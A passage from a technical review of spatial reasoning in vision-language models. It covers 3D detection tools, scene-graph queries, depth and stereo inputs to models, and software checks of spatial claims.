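| Distance (MRA) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Object size (MRA) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Nearest or farthest object | 94.9% | 92.1% | 69.3% | 67.4% |
| Direction | 100.0% | 80.0% | 89.0% | 73.4% |

Replacing the script with the model while keeping the true boxes lowered the distance score by 0.03, which is the error from tool use. Replacing the true boxes with WildDet3D's while keeping the script lowered it by 0.23, which is the error from perception. A better detector would therefore improve the distance score far more than a better language model would.

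The opposite is true for direction. Imprecise boxes lowered the score by only 11 points, because the direction tool ignores heights and sizes and calculates an angle from the centres of three objects. The model's use of the tools lowered the score by 20 points with true boxes and about 16 with WildDet3D.

Every condition used the recorded camera positions and pictures selected with the true boxes, so the table leaves out errors in tracking the camera and choosing a view, both of which a robot would make. The three detectors had also trained on other scenes from the same collection, which probably made their task easier than it would be in an unfamiliar building.

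The script's score isn't always an upper limit on the model's either. With Cube R-CNN, the model scored 0.32 and the script 0.28, because when Cube R-CNN found no box for an object, the script scored zero, but the model guessed from the pictures and was sometimes close.

### Why the model sometimes skipped the tools

Even with true boxes, Qwen3.5-4B answered 67 of the 290 direction questions (23%) without calling a tool, compared with 3% to 6% on the other tasks. One question asked where a dresser would be for someone standing by a wall picture and facing the radiator. The model described what was visible in the pictures and wrongly concluded that the dresser "should be to my right".

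Grange and Glantz attribute this to the questions seeming answerable just by looking. That is plausible, since "left or right?" seems easier to judge at a glance than "how many centimetres?", but they didn't test it. In any case, the model's accuracy on direction without tools was 25.9%, below the 29.3% expected from random guessing.

If the model guessed correctly on about a quarter of the 67 questions it answered without the tools, it must have been right on about 96% of the questions where it used them. Nearly all of its direction errors with true boxes would then come from not measuring. The simplest fix may be for the software to reject any spatial answer not supported by a tool call, although the study didn't try this.

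The model rarely had trouble ordering the steps. The main tests gave it the steps for each kind of question, but in a smaller test with ground-truth boxes it had to work out the sequence itself. There it matched its earlier scores on distance, size and nearest objects, but it skipped the tools in 30% of cases on direction questions.

This worked only after Grange and Glantz rewrote the error messages to name the missing step. Before that, when the model requested a distance before the boxes were ready, it got the message "No 3D box found" and repeated the same request. In a test of 80 questions, the rewrite reduced failed calls from 138 to 36 and raised the MRA on distance from 0.58 to 0.88. However, the model also answered 14 questions without any tool, up from 5.

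### Training a model to use tools

Connecting a large model to tools without training it to use them can lower its accuracy on some tasks even when it helps on others. Chen and colleagues found that doing this with GPT-5 raised its accuracy at judging which of two points is closer from 66% to 90%. But on RoboSpatial, a benchmark of spatial relations and free space, GPT-5's score fell from 58.4% to 55.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 57.4% to 52.9%. They report that the models overused the tools and misread some of the results.

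They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to use the tools. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different sequences of calls and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. This method alone averaged only 19.8% over three benchmarks, because with more than ten tools there are too many possible sequences.

*SpaceTools* therefore first uses reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on a single tool, which points to a named object. It then trains a fresh copy to imitate 2,000 of the first copy's solutions and 6,000 correct solutions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced with the full set of tools. The final stage is reinforcement learning with all the tools.

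The finished model averaged 52.5% on the same three benchmarks. It had already reached 51.0% before the last stage, so most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. On RoboSpatial it scored 70.0%, while the same base model scored at most 58.0% after training on the same questions without tools.

These benchmarks contain no questions about distances in metres, and their depth estimates come from Depth Pro. But the researchers used a physical depth camera, a ZED 2, when they tested the trained model on a robot arm. The model picked up the right object in five of six tasks with descriptions such as "the far coconut water". With the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in three and GPT-5 in two. The trained model started moving after 10 seconds, compared with 30 and 36 seconds for the other two.

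Six tasks are too few for a reliable ranking, but one failure on the arm shows how a tool can cause an error. All three models failed to pick up a soft toy because the pointing tool couldn't tell it from a hard one, so the depth camera measured the wrong object. On a separate test of where to grasp, the researchers traced 7 of 30 failures to the model's reasoning and 23 to the tools, which stay the same even when training improves how the model uses them.

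### A map that the model can query

The tools above search for an object again each time a question mentions it. A 3D scene graph avoids this by storing a list of objects with their positions, sizes and relations, which a program can query. *SpaceMCP* (Izhac, Yoshida and Clark, 2026) builds one from an ordinary video of a room and connects it to a VLM through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside programs.

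The first stage is the same for every question. The software takes one frame per second of video, and the network Depth Anything 3 estimates the depth of every pixel and the camera's path and lens parameters. The software uses these estimates to place the pixels as points in one shared space. It then fits a plane to the floor and a rectangle to the room. A minute of video takes about eight seconds to process on a data-centre graphics processor.

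The software adds objects only when a question requires them. The VLM names them, SAM 3 outlines them in the images, and the software collects the points inside the outlines. It discards the 15% of points with the least certain depth, keeps the largest cluster of those remaining, and fits a box around it. Adding four objects takes about 6.5 seconds, and later queries about them take milliseconds.

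Someone might ask where the door is for a person who stands at the sofa and faces the TV. The VLM writes a single plan that adds the three objects, sets the direction from the sofa to the TV, and gets the door's bearing relative to that direction. If the software returns 62 degrees, where 0 is straight ahead and 90 is to the right, the model can answer "front-right". For distances, the software finds the closest pair of points on the two objects.

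With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the VLM, this system raised the score on VSI-Bench from 55.8 to 71.8 without any training. It scored 88.3 on absolute distance, while the best specially trained model in the comparison scored 53.4.

Izhac and colleagues don't say how many questions they used, but every VSI-Bench score they report fits 29 questions per task, or about 290 of the benchmark's more than 5,000. A gain of 16 points on 290 questions is too large to be due to chance. Results for single tasks are much less certain, because each question is worth 3.4 points.

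### Callable tools against the same facts as text

The software could also skip the tools and write everything in the map into the prompt. Izhac and colleagues tested this with the same VLM and the same estimated geometry. One prompt listed only the positions of the objects named in the question. A fuller prompt added their sizes, the room's dimensions and the distance between every pair. The table shows the scores on VSI-Bench and two similar benchmarks, MMSI-Bench (separate pictures) and VSTI-Bench (questions about a moving camera).

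| What the model received | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | VSTI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 55.8 | 34.3 | 52.3 |
| Pictures and positions as text | 61.9 | 14.8 | 53.8 |
| Pictures and full facts as text | 61.7 | 41.4 | 65.5 |
| Pictures and callable tools | 71.8 | 49.2 | 67.6 |

The tools did best on all three, but the size of their advantage is uncertain. If VSTI-Bench also used 29 questions per task, the 2.1-point lead over the full text comes from three questions. The 10.1-point lead on VSI-Bench is more convincing.

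Part of that lead may come from extra information rather than from the tools' form. The text left out directions from an imagined viewpoint, which make up three tenths of the VSI-Bench score. Izhac and colleagues explain that there are too many possible viewpoints to list. That is true of a whole room, but three named objects allow only six combinations of where to stand, what to face and what to locate, and a fairer text version could have listed them all.

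The case for queries is much stronger when the map is large. *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (Ray, Arkin and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on maps that a walking robot had built with physical depth cameras. One map covered a floor of a university building and contained 65 objects. The other covered about a kilometre of a summer camp and contained 314 objects and almost 16,000 small patches of ground.

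GPT-4.1 answered 75% of questions about the small map correctly when given the map as text, and 85% when it could query a database. On the large map, accuracy fell to 33% with text and 77% with the database. The prompt containing the large map was about 580,000 tokens (word fragments) long, even though the researchers had left out much of the map, while the queries needed a few thousand. *Yggdrasil* (2026), which describes a scene graph with built-in queries such as "nearest object", adds that passing a map as text is slow relative to how quickly a robot has to react.

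However, letting a model call functions to read a map does not always help. When GPT-4.1 had to write Python programs to read the maps, it scored 51% on the small map and 32% on the large one, no better than with text. Ray and colleagues found that it often misused the map-reading functions, whereas the database used a common query language that the model had probably learned in training.

All of these questions concern the contents of the map. If the bag's position in the map is off by 2 m, a model that reports that position still receives a full score.

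### How a wrong entry spreads

In *SpaceMCP*, an object that SAM 3 can't find causes little trouble, because the system falls back on the VLM's direct answer from the video when the query fails. It did so on 2.5% of VSI-Bench questions.

A bad mask is more dangerous. If the outline of a chair includes part of the wall, the software still produces a box and a distance, with nothing to mark them as doubtful, and every later query about the chair uses the same faulty points. The only safeguard is that the VLM may reject an implausible value when it writes the answer. It could reject a chair width of 6 m, but a distance of 2.4 m would be plausible even if the true distance were 3.0 m.

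SpaceMCP calculates distance between the closest pair of points, which makes stray points more harmful than they would be with a median over the mask. The result depends on just two points, so a small patch of wall that survives the filters can determine it.

Counting is another weakness of the map. SpaceMCP scored 46.2 on counting tasks, while VST-7B, a specially trained model, scored 82.1. To count chairs, the software has to decide which outlines in different pictures belong to the same chair, and it may merge two outlines if their points come within 0.5 m of each other. It can therefore merge small neighbouring objects into one, or count a large object twice when pictures show it from opposite sides. Izhac and colleagues suggest letting the VLM count from the pictures instead.

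A stored map also needs a way to correct mistakes. In a demonstration by Ray and colleagues, a user asked the robot what objects it had recorded and noticed that it had labelled a bag as a bicycle. The user pointed out the mistake, the language model changed the label in the database, and the robot fetched the bag. This works when someone first asks a question that reveals the mistake. A wrong position is harder to notice in a list than a wrong name, and a correct entry becomes wrong when somebody moves the object.

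### What measured depth would and would not fix

The two largest improvements here, to 0.74 in *Seeing Is Not Measuring* and to 71.8 in *SpaceMCP*, both depend on estimated geometry. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, the camera positions were recorded, but networks estimated each box from a single picture. In *SpaceMCP*, a network estimated the depth, the camera's path, and the scale of the whole scene.

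A depth camera would supply that scale directly. It would also remove errors like the 10 km outlier, because no depth camera outputs such values. When Saccon and colleagues made this replacement on a tabletop, their typical error fell from 71 to 12 mm, which suggests the gain could be substantial in a room too. Neither Grange and Glantz nor Izhac and colleagues ran their systems with measured depth.

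True boxes raise the result from 0.74 to 0.94, but a sensor would add less. True boxes are always on the right object and include hidden parts, such as the back of a sofa, whereas a depth camera measures only visible surfaces. SpaceMCP underestimates the size of objects that the video never shows in full, and exact depth would not change that. It also would not change the masks, the merging of objects or the choice between surface and centre distance. Measured depth makes no difference when the model doesn't call the tool.

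Some direct evidence comes from augmented reality. In *Words into World*, Guo and Höllerer (2025) built an assistant for the Meta Quest 3 headset that answers spoken questions, such as how far a robot arm is from its emergency stop button. A VLM names the relevant objects, a detector draws boxes around them, and the software combines several readings from the headset's depth map inside each box. Depending on the question, the assistant also calls tools for measuring, filtering or comparing.

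On questions about distance, the full system had a mean error of 3.1 cm. Without the depth map, it assumed that objects lay on a flat surface such as the desk or the floor, and the error rose to 4.9 cm. The VLM alone, given only the picture, had a mean error of 7.8 cm. The flat-surface assumption therefore accounts for more than half of the full system's improvement over the VLM alone, though it works badly for objects that aren't on such a surface, such as a lamp on the wall.

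Guo and Höllerer don't report the true distances, so these errors are hard to judge. An error of 3.1 cm is less than 2% of the distance between objects 2 m apart, but about 10% for objects 30 cm apart. They also tested on single captured frames, which leaves out errors that arise when the wearer's head or the objects move.

The paper describes the response time as under a second, but the median it reports is 4.7 seconds, and 5.4 seconds for questions that need tools. By then, the distance from a walking wearer to an object can be out of date, but the distance between two fixed objects is unchanged.

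## Can a model read depth data directly?

In the systems described so far, ordinary software reads the sensor, and the model receives a measurement or requests one. Another approach is to give the model the depth map itself. The system would then need no detector, mask or measuring tool, and the model could answer questions that a single measurement can't, such as whether a robot's arm will clear the edge of a table. But VLMs that have not trained on depth maps gain little from them. Training helps considerably, but a trained model still generates the distance itself, so its answer can differ from the sensor reading.

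### Depth pictures and untrained models

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether depth pictures help models recognise collisions. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, uses a simulator in which a Spot robot shares rooms with a person. For each clip, a model receives pictures from three moments, taken by a camera on the robot's arm and another on the person's head.

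In the first task, the model decides whether the robot is safe, touching the walls or furniture, or touching the person. In the second, it predicts whether either kind of collision will happen within about a second. Each task has 450 clips, split equally among the three answers, so random guessing would score 33%.

The researchers presented the clips in nine ways: colour pictures alone, four kinds of depth picture alone, and colour pictures with each kind of depth picture. The depth came either from the simulator or from a network that predicts it, and the pictures showed it in grey or false colours. The simulator's depth is exact except for rounding to steps of about 4 cm, so it stands in for a very good sensor. The table gives the accuracy for five of these inputs, with the current state first and the early warning second.

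| Input | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 53.3 / 43.3 | 47.1 / 49.3 | 51.1 / 43.3 |
| Exact depth in grey | 44.4 / 43.3 | 45.6 / 50.4 | 43.8 / 44.9 |
| Exact depth in false colours | 40.0 / 47.6 | 45.6 / 52.4 | 39.8 / 42.2 |
| Colour and exact depth in grey | 53.1 / 43.1 | 48.9 / 49.3 | 48.0 / 43.3 |
| Colour and predicted depth in grey | 47.3 / 44.9 | 46.0 / 50.2 | 50.2 / 42.7 |

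Each figure has a margin of error of about five points. Adding exact grey depth to the colour pictures never changed the accuracy by more than that. Depth in false colours gave the best early-warning score, 52.4%, but that is only three points above the same model's score with colour pictures.

Given only grey depth pictures, the three models averaged 44.6% on the current state whether the depth was exact or predicted. If they had been reading distances from the pictures, they should have scored higher with exact depth, unless the predicted depth was already nearly perfect.

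Most of the missed contacts involved the room rather than the person. Averaged over the test conditions, the models recognised 39% of collisions with the person but only 21% of collisions with walls and furniture. In one typical error, a wall filled the arm camera's view, but the model ruled it out as a hazard because the robot's body was behind the camera. When the robot was about to hit a wall or furniture, about half of the errors were warnings about the person.

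The false-alarm rate is the share of near-miss clips for which the model predicts a collision of either kind. In a near miss, the robot comes within 1.5 m of the person without touching anything. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 64% with colour pictures, 62% with grey depth and 70% with both. There are only 50 near-miss clips, so Wang and colleagues treat differences below about 20 points as noise.

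GPT-5.5's published rates need more caution. Its 77.3% rate with colour pictures can't be a share of 50 clips, because that would be 38.65 clips. It matches 116 of 150, the total number of safe clips in the task. Its 92.0% rate with colour and predicted depth matches 46 of 50. The apparent rise may therefore come from counting different clips.

A low false-alarm rate can also mean that a model rarely warns at all. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, had a false-alarm rate of 14% with false-colour depth, but with the same input it recognised the current state correctly in only 39.8% of clips, its second-lowest score.

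The clips are hard even for people. An expert using colour images from the same two cameras scored 61% on both tasks. With two more cameras filming the scene from outside, the expert scored about 75%, and GPT-5.5 rose from 53.3% to 58.2% on the current-state task. The extra views helped GPT-5.5 more than the depth data did. All three models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

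### Why exact depth did not help

A distance from a camera helps a robot avoid collisions only if the model can relate it to the robot's body. The arm camera could measure 0.78 m to a wall while the robot's rear corner is touching a table. To detect this, the model would need to know where the camera is on the robot and how far the body extends in each direction. The prompt gave the robot's length and width and the arm camera's approximate position, but none of the nine inputs included its exact position.

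A map drawn from above, showing the paths of the robot and the person, had a clearer effect, cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarms from 64% to 28%. The map shows the distance between the robot and the person directly, whereas the model has to calculate it from a depth picture. However, the model's accuracy on the current state fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, because the map doesn't show whether two surfaces are touching.

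Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a wheeled robot among walking people, with a motion-capture system tracking the true positions. From colour pictures taken by a camera on one person's head, the model had to decide whether the robot was within 1 m. It was right in 26 of 50 clips (52%), no better than guessing, but its decision matched its own distance estimates in 49.

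GPT-5.5 therefore applied the 1 m rule correctly to wrong distances. In 6 of the 20 pictures where the robot was more than 2 m away, it estimated that the robot was within 1 m. The researchers did not try giving it measured distances as text. Since it follows the rule consistently, a correct number would probably help it more than a depth picture.

### Estimated depth on robot tasks

Tests with more varied questions give similar results. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MV-RoboBench, which has 1,708 multiple-choice questions about robot arms filmed from several cameras. The questions include which objects are closer together and which of several paths the arm could follow. In one condition, the researchers added depth that the network MoGe-2 had estimated from the pictures, so this did not test measured depth.

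Depth raised GPT-4.1's average score from 29.9% to 33.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 20.8% to 21.1%, and Gemma-3-12B from 20.5% to 20.4%. Feng and colleagues conclude that depth helps only models with enough capacity to use it.

That conclusion rests on GPT-4.1, the only model that improved. The other two scored about the same as random guessing (19.7%) with or without depth, so they may have failed for reasons unrelated to distance. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the questions about distance rose by less than two points, and its largest gain was on choosing a path. The depth condition did not include GPT-5, which scored 56.4% without depth and would have been a more informative test.

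The way a VLM processes images helps explain why depth pictures fail. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. The language model processes these tokens along with the tokens for the words. An encoder trained on photographs has learned to treat a pale patch as brightly lit or light in colour. In a depth picture, a pale patch can mean that something is far away, and the encoder has not been trained to convert that shade into metres.

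### Adding depth to the image

Three systems from 2024 introduced the main ways of training a VLM on depth. SpatialVLM was trained on questions whose answers used distances estimated from ordinary pictures. SpatialRGPT took a depth map as a second image, and SpatialBot could retrieve depth values as text. These designs did not guarantee accuracy. SpatialRGPT, for example, was among the less accurate models in the ViewDiag tests.

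Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *SD-VLM*, chose a simpler method, which adds depth to the existing image tokens. Their software averages the depth over each patch and converts the average into a list of numbers as long as the patch's token. It then adds the two lists together, so the language model has no extra tokens to process. If D is the average depth and n the length of the list, the entries come in pairs:

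sin(D / 10000^(2t/n)) and cos(D / 10000^(2t/n)), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

With depth in metres, the first pair is (0.14, −0.99) for 3 m and (−0.76, −0.65) for 4 m, so a small change in depth produces a clear change in the numbers. This pair repeats every 6.28 m, so 3 m and 9.28 m give the same values. Later pairs change more slowly, and their values differ between these two depths. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have long used the same formula to mark the position of each word in a sentence.

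Averaging over a patch blends surfaces at the edges of objects, so a patch that is half chair at 3 m and half wall at 5 m gets a depth of 4 m. Patches in the middle of the chair are unaffected, but a thin pole may never fill a whole patch.

The training data matter as much as the encoding. Chen and colleagues took sizes and distances from 3D scans of about 2,000 indoor scenes and turned them into 700,000 questions and answers. Earlier datasets relied on networks to estimate these values, so a model could learn the networks' errors. Some of the new questions are about objects that are not in the picture, to teach the model not to invent them.

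SD-VLM outperformed GPT-4o by 26.9% and InternVL3-78B by 25.6% on about 1,000 questions from scans it had not trained on. These margins reflect both depth data and training on similar questions. The test scenes also come from the same collections as the training scenes, so one should not expect the same improvement for a robot in a factory.

At inference, SD-VLM accepts a depth map from any source. If none is available, another network estimates one from the image. Readers therefore need to check whether each result used measured or estimated depth.

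### Giving depth its own tokens

In *SpatialPoint*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) kept depth separate from colour. Their model identifies points where a robot should act, such as the handle of a cup or a free spot 10 cm to its left. They copied the VLM's image encoder and trained the copy to process depth maps. The language model receives the colour tokens, then the depth tokens between special markers, then the instruction.

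The software first spreads each depth value over the three colour channels of an image. A single channel has only 256 levels, so a range of 10 m is divided into steps of about 4 cm, as in TouchSafeBench. Three channels together can distinguish more than 16 million levels, which is more than enough to record depth to the millimetre.

Training has two stages. In the first, only the new depth encoder changes. The encoder learns to produce tokens that the language model can use, while the rest of the model stays fixed so that it keeps what it has already learned. In the second stage, the whole model trains together.

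The training data contain 2.6 million questions. A network estimated all the depth from single images. The benchmark uses the same estimator, so its results are also for estimated depth. The paper often refers to "RGB-D" data, a term that usually means colour and depth from a sensor.

Although the model was trained on estimated depth maps, it may also be able to read maps from a depth camera. For a point on a surface, the correct answer in training was the map's value at that point, even if the estimator had the scale wrong, so the model could learn to read the map without learning the estimator's scale. But a depth camera leaves some pixels empty, while the estimated maps had a value everywhere.

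### What a depth map leaves out

A depth map alone doesn't give sideways positions. At a depth of 3 m, a point 184 pixels to the right of the image centre is 1.0 m to the right if the focal length is 552 pixels, but only 0.5 m if it is 1,104 pixels. A model needs the camera's intrinsics, or something equivalent, to tell these cases apart.

SD-VLM does not receive the camera intrinsics. Chen and colleagues expect it to learn the conversion from the many measured sizes and distances in its training data. This can work for cameras like those that recorded the training scenes, but a robot with a much wider lens would probably get wrong distances between objects, even from a perfect depth map.

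A point map avoids this problem. Software uses the depth and the intrinsics to calculate all three coordinates of the surface at each pixel, and the model receives these along with the image features for the same place. However, the point map is only as accurate as its source. Across nine networks that reconstruct geometry from ordinary pictures, *UniMetric* cut the average depth error by 54.2% by correcting only the scale.

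A model that is given coordinates may not use them. *DK-VLM* (2026) points out that training on final answers gives the geometric part of a model no explicit target. A model could learn to give typical distances without using the coordinates.

DK-VLM therefore has an additional training task, in which the model takes pairs of image patches and predicts the direction from one to the other and the distance d between them, expressed as log(1 + d). The logarithm gives more weight to errors at short distances. An increase from 1 m to 2 m changes the target by 0.41, while an increase from 9 m to 10 m changes it by 0.10. This suits a robot arm, for which an error of a metre matters far more when the object is close.

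### Filling the gaps in LiDAR

LiDAR creates a further problem for models trained on complete depth maps, because it measures only a small share of the pixels. A scan that puts 10,000 points into a 640 × 480 pixel image covers about 3% of it. A 14 × 14 pixel patch would then have, on average, about six readings and 190 empty pixels.

If all six readings are 3.0 m and the software stores the empty pixels as zeros, averaging the whole patch, as SD-VLM does, would give 0.09 m. A chair 3 m away would then appear in the model's input as almost touching the lens. Averaging only the valid readings solves this for patches that have any. But LiDAR points lie along widely spaced lines, so many patches have none, and a model trained only on complete maps has had no empty patches in its training data.

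The usual remedy is to fill in the depth map before the model receives it. Software can interpolate between nearby readings or fit a network's estimates to them, as SpatialMind-Benchmark does for its reference distances. Either way, most of the depths in the finished map are estimates, even though the readings came from a LiDAR.

Filling in a depth map can also erase small objects. In Edge-BehAV's outdoor tests, a traffic cone 10 m away returned too few points for a measurement. If every nearby beam had missed the cone and hit a wall at 14 m, the filled-in map would have shown 14 m where the cone stood, and even a model that read the map perfectly would have given the wrong distance. Edge-BehAV prevents this error by not measuring from fewer than seven points, but this rule can't be applied to a filled-in map alone because the map no longer shows how many points there were.

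Another option is to keep the gaps and mark them. *FoveaVLA* (2026), a system that turns pictures and instructions into arm movements, stores a second map showing which depth values are valid. The system rejects failed matches between the two images of its stereo camera and depths outside 0.2 to 3.0 m. A VLM could use such a map to distinguish "very close" from "not measured", but only if it had been trained with one.

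A model can also process the LiDAR points as a list of coordinates instead of a picture, so there are no empty pixels to fill. *Retrieve-to-Localize* takes this approach. The drawback is that points need a separate encoder, which has to learn how its features relate to words, while a depth map can use a copy of the image encoder.

### Learning from two pictures

A model can learn geometry from a stereo camera without being given a depth map. It receives the left and right images and learns to work out depth from them. Xu's StereoVLM divides this process into steps that follow the geometry.

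The model first learns to find the same surface point in both pictures, then to estimate the point's disparity, which is its shift between them. Next it learns to convert disparity into depth in metres using the camera's calibration. It learns to answer questions about objects and their positions only after these steps.

Xu found that training on disparity worked substantially better in unfamiliar environments than training directly on depth. This may be because the same depth produces different disparities when the spacing between the lenses changes. With a focal length of 552 pixels, a chair at 3 m shifts by 9.2 pixels between the two images if the lenses are 5 cm apart, but by 18.4 pixels if they are 10 cm apart.

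A model trained with the narrower camera to estimate metres directly from pictures might treat a shift of 18.4 pixels as 1.5 m. A model that reports the shift, or disparity, does not need retraining, because the calibration accounts for the change of camera: 552 × 0.10 / 18.4 = 3.0 m. Training directly on depth also lets the model rely on what rooms usually look like. Training on disparity makes that harder, because the model has to compare the pictures to get the disparity exactly right.

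The eight-billion-parameter version reached a depth accuracy of 95.17% on Stereo3D-Bench, Xu's own benchmark. This measure normally counts an estimate as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. For a chair at 3 m, any answer from 2.4 m to 3.75 m would pass, so a high score means that large errors are rare but doesn't show that the distances are precise. The model averaged 66.98 on questions about objects, which suggests that estimating the depth of a point is easier than using that depth to answer a question.

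The training also raised the average score on five other spatial benchmarks by 3.54 points and the success rate on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for robots, by 4.3 percentage points. These gains are modest, but they make it less likely that the model learned only the format of Xu's questions.

Xu also altered the model's input to test what its answers depended on. The results indicate that the model benefits from valid geometry between the two pictures, and that neither the additional image tokens nor typical distances fully explain its performance. Most depth-trained models lack this kind of evidence. A simple test of the same idea would be to supply the left picture twice, which would keep the number of tokens and the visible objects the same but make the disparity zero everywhere. A model that still gave sensible distances would be relying on typical distances.

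Several robot systems leave stereo matching to a specialised network instead. *StereoVLA* (2025) combines features from a VLM with geometric features from FoundationStereo, a network trained on millions of stereo pairs, because existing robot models make poor use of a raw stereo pair. It also learns to predict the depth of points near where the robot will touch an object, since points chosen at random would mostly fall on the background. *ExStereo* (2026) reconstructs the scene from the stereo pair and renders it as new images for the robot's model.

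Specialised software still has to apply the calibration correctly. *FoveaVLA* estimates disparity in pictures of 640 by 360 pixels and adjusts for any resizing before calculating depth. If software halved the width of the example picture, the chair's shift would fall from 9.2 to 4.6 pixels. The focal length in pixels would also halve, so the depth would remain 3.0 m. Using the old focal length of 552 pixels would wrongly give 6.0 m.

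### Why the answer can differ from the reading

A language model writes a distance one token at a time, like any other text. Depth data make the correct digits more likely, but they don't guarantee that the model will write the value in the depth map. This is true whether the depth is measured or estimated.

SpatialPoint writes each point as two numbers for its position in the picture and one for its depth in millimetres. The benchmark pictures had no sensor depth, so the same estimated depth map served as both the model's input and the correct answer. The depth error therefore shows how accurately the model reproduced a value it had already received, not how close that value was to the true distance.

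SpatialPoint's answers differed from the reference by an average of 17.2 mm, compared with 217.9 mm for RoboBrain 2.5, a robotics model, and 574.8 mm for Qwen3-VL-4B. The comparison favours SpatialPoint because its answers and the reference came from the same estimator. SpatialPoint also placed more of its points in the right region of the picture, 79.0% compared with 74.1% for RoboBrain.

For points in the right region, SpatialPoint's depth differed from the depth map by 9.3 mm on average. That difference is small enough for most spoken answers but would take up much of a gripper's tolerance. For points outside the region, the difference was 54.4 mm. One likely cause is that the model wrote the depth of the intended object but placed the point just beyond its edge, where the map gives the background's depth.

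Software could remove the copying error by looking up the depth at the point the model chose, as the dice-handling arm does. But if the point lay just outside the object, the lookup would return the background's depth, while the model's own number might have been close to correct.

A lookup doesn't work for points in empty space, because they have no sensor reading. Finding a spot 10 cm to the left of a cup requires combining the cup's position with the offset. SpatialPoint does this inside the model, and about 51% of its points were in the requested direction, compared with 8% for RoboBrain and 5% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Zhu and colleagues don't compare it with a program that measures the cup's position and adds the offset, which would be a harder test.

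*Retrieve-to-Localize* ties coordinates more closely to the sensor by calculating them directly from LiDAR points, so its model can select the wrong points but can't miscopy the measured values.

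## How can a spatial statement be checked, and when should the system decline to answer?

A model can have a correct sensor reading and still write a wrong distance or put an object on the wrong side. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the finished answer with the data before anyone hears it. The software needs a definite test for each part of the answer and a rule for cases the data can't settle.

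### From a sentence to a test

Suppose a robot's VLM answers, "The chair is 3 m away, left of the table and near it, and nobody is behind it." The robot has measured the chair from the earlier example at 3.00 m ahead and 0.60 m to the right, and the table at 4.00 m ahead and 1.01 m to the left.

The software first splits the sentence into single claims, since a sentence can be partly true. For each claim, it identifies the objects, determines the reference frame and turns the words into a calculation on measured positions. It then compares the result with a limit and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot be measured".

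| Claim | What the words have to mean | What the data show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair is 3 m away | Between 2.5 and 3.5 m from the camera in a straight line | 3.06 m | Supported |
| It is left of the table | Left from the camera's viewpoint | 1.61 m to the right of it | Contradicted |
| It is near the table | Centres less than 1 m apart | 1.90 m | Contradicted |
| Nobody is behind it | No person in the space the chair hides | No readings from that space | Cannot be measured |

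Language models can split text into separate spatial claims fairly well. In *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model extract the spatial claims from another's written reasoning. Measured against human annotations of 100 responses, it found about 95% of the claims, and about 89% of its extractions were right in every detail. The missing 5% matter because the software can't check claims it doesn't extract.

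The claim also has to specify its objects and viewpoint. One test item in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) defines A as the object in a red box and B as the observer, fixes the viewpoint, and then states that B is in front of A. This wording is clumsy but much less ambiguous.

Each spatial relation needs its own geometric test. *RelWitness* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists such tests for colour and depth images. "On" requires one object to be above the other, with almost no gap between them and some overlap when seen from above. "Inside" requires most of one object to lie within the other's volume. "Facing" requires an object with a front, so the test can't be applied to a round stool. "Belongs to" usually has no geometric test. The list is useful as a design, but the paper's numerical results are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the tests work.

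Some claims will always end up in the last category. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026), the software could not verify 14.2% of reasoning steps. The main causes were abstract claims (42%), hidden objects (31%) and unclear references (18%). A more precise sensor would not fix any of these, but another viewpoint could help with hidden objects.

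### "Left of" needs a viewpoint and "near" needs a threshold

To test "left of", the software calculates how far one object is to the viewer's right of the other:

s = (p_chair − p_table) · r

Here p_chair and p_table are the measured positions, and r is an arrow one metre long pointing to the viewer's right. A negative s means the chair is to the left of the table. From the robot's camera, s is 1.61 m, so the claim is false. For a person across the room who faces the robot, r points the opposite way and s is −1.61 m, so the same claim is true. Improving the depth camera would not determine which viewpoint the speaker meant.

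"Near" has a different problem, which is that its truth depends on the threshold. If the chair and the table are 1.90 m apart, the claim that they are near each other fails with a threshold of 1 m and passes with one of 2 m. No single threshold suits every object either, because 1.90 m is a long way between a cup and its saucer but very little between two parked cars. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divide the distance by the size of the objects and the room. It is simpler to replace "near the table" with "1.9 m from the table" and let the listener judge whether that is near.

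A badly written test can reject true claims. Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, compared two objects' bounding boxes in an image and described their relation with one word, chosen by whether the objects were farther apart horizontally or vertically. If a cup is 60 pixels to the left of a plate and 80 pixels above it, the rule returns "above" and counts a true claim of "left" as a contradiction.

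This may be one reason why agreement with the boxes predicted the errors of an older VLM, BLIP-2, no better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.493, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Combining it with the overlap of the boxes, the detector's confidence and the VLM's own confidence raised the AUROC to 0.674. Testing the claim itself ("is the cup farther left?") would be safer than choosing one word and comparing it with the claim.

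### Checking against boxes in the picture

*RelCheck* corrects a VLM's answer using three kinds of evidence, about objects, relations and geometry. A detector draws boxes around the objects the answer mentions, and another VLM answers questions about details such as colour. For relations, a network turns the picture into a scene graph of short statements such as "people sitting on sidewalk". The geometric evidence comes from the boxes. The software calls one object left of another only if the centre of its box is more than 8% of the picture's width farther left.

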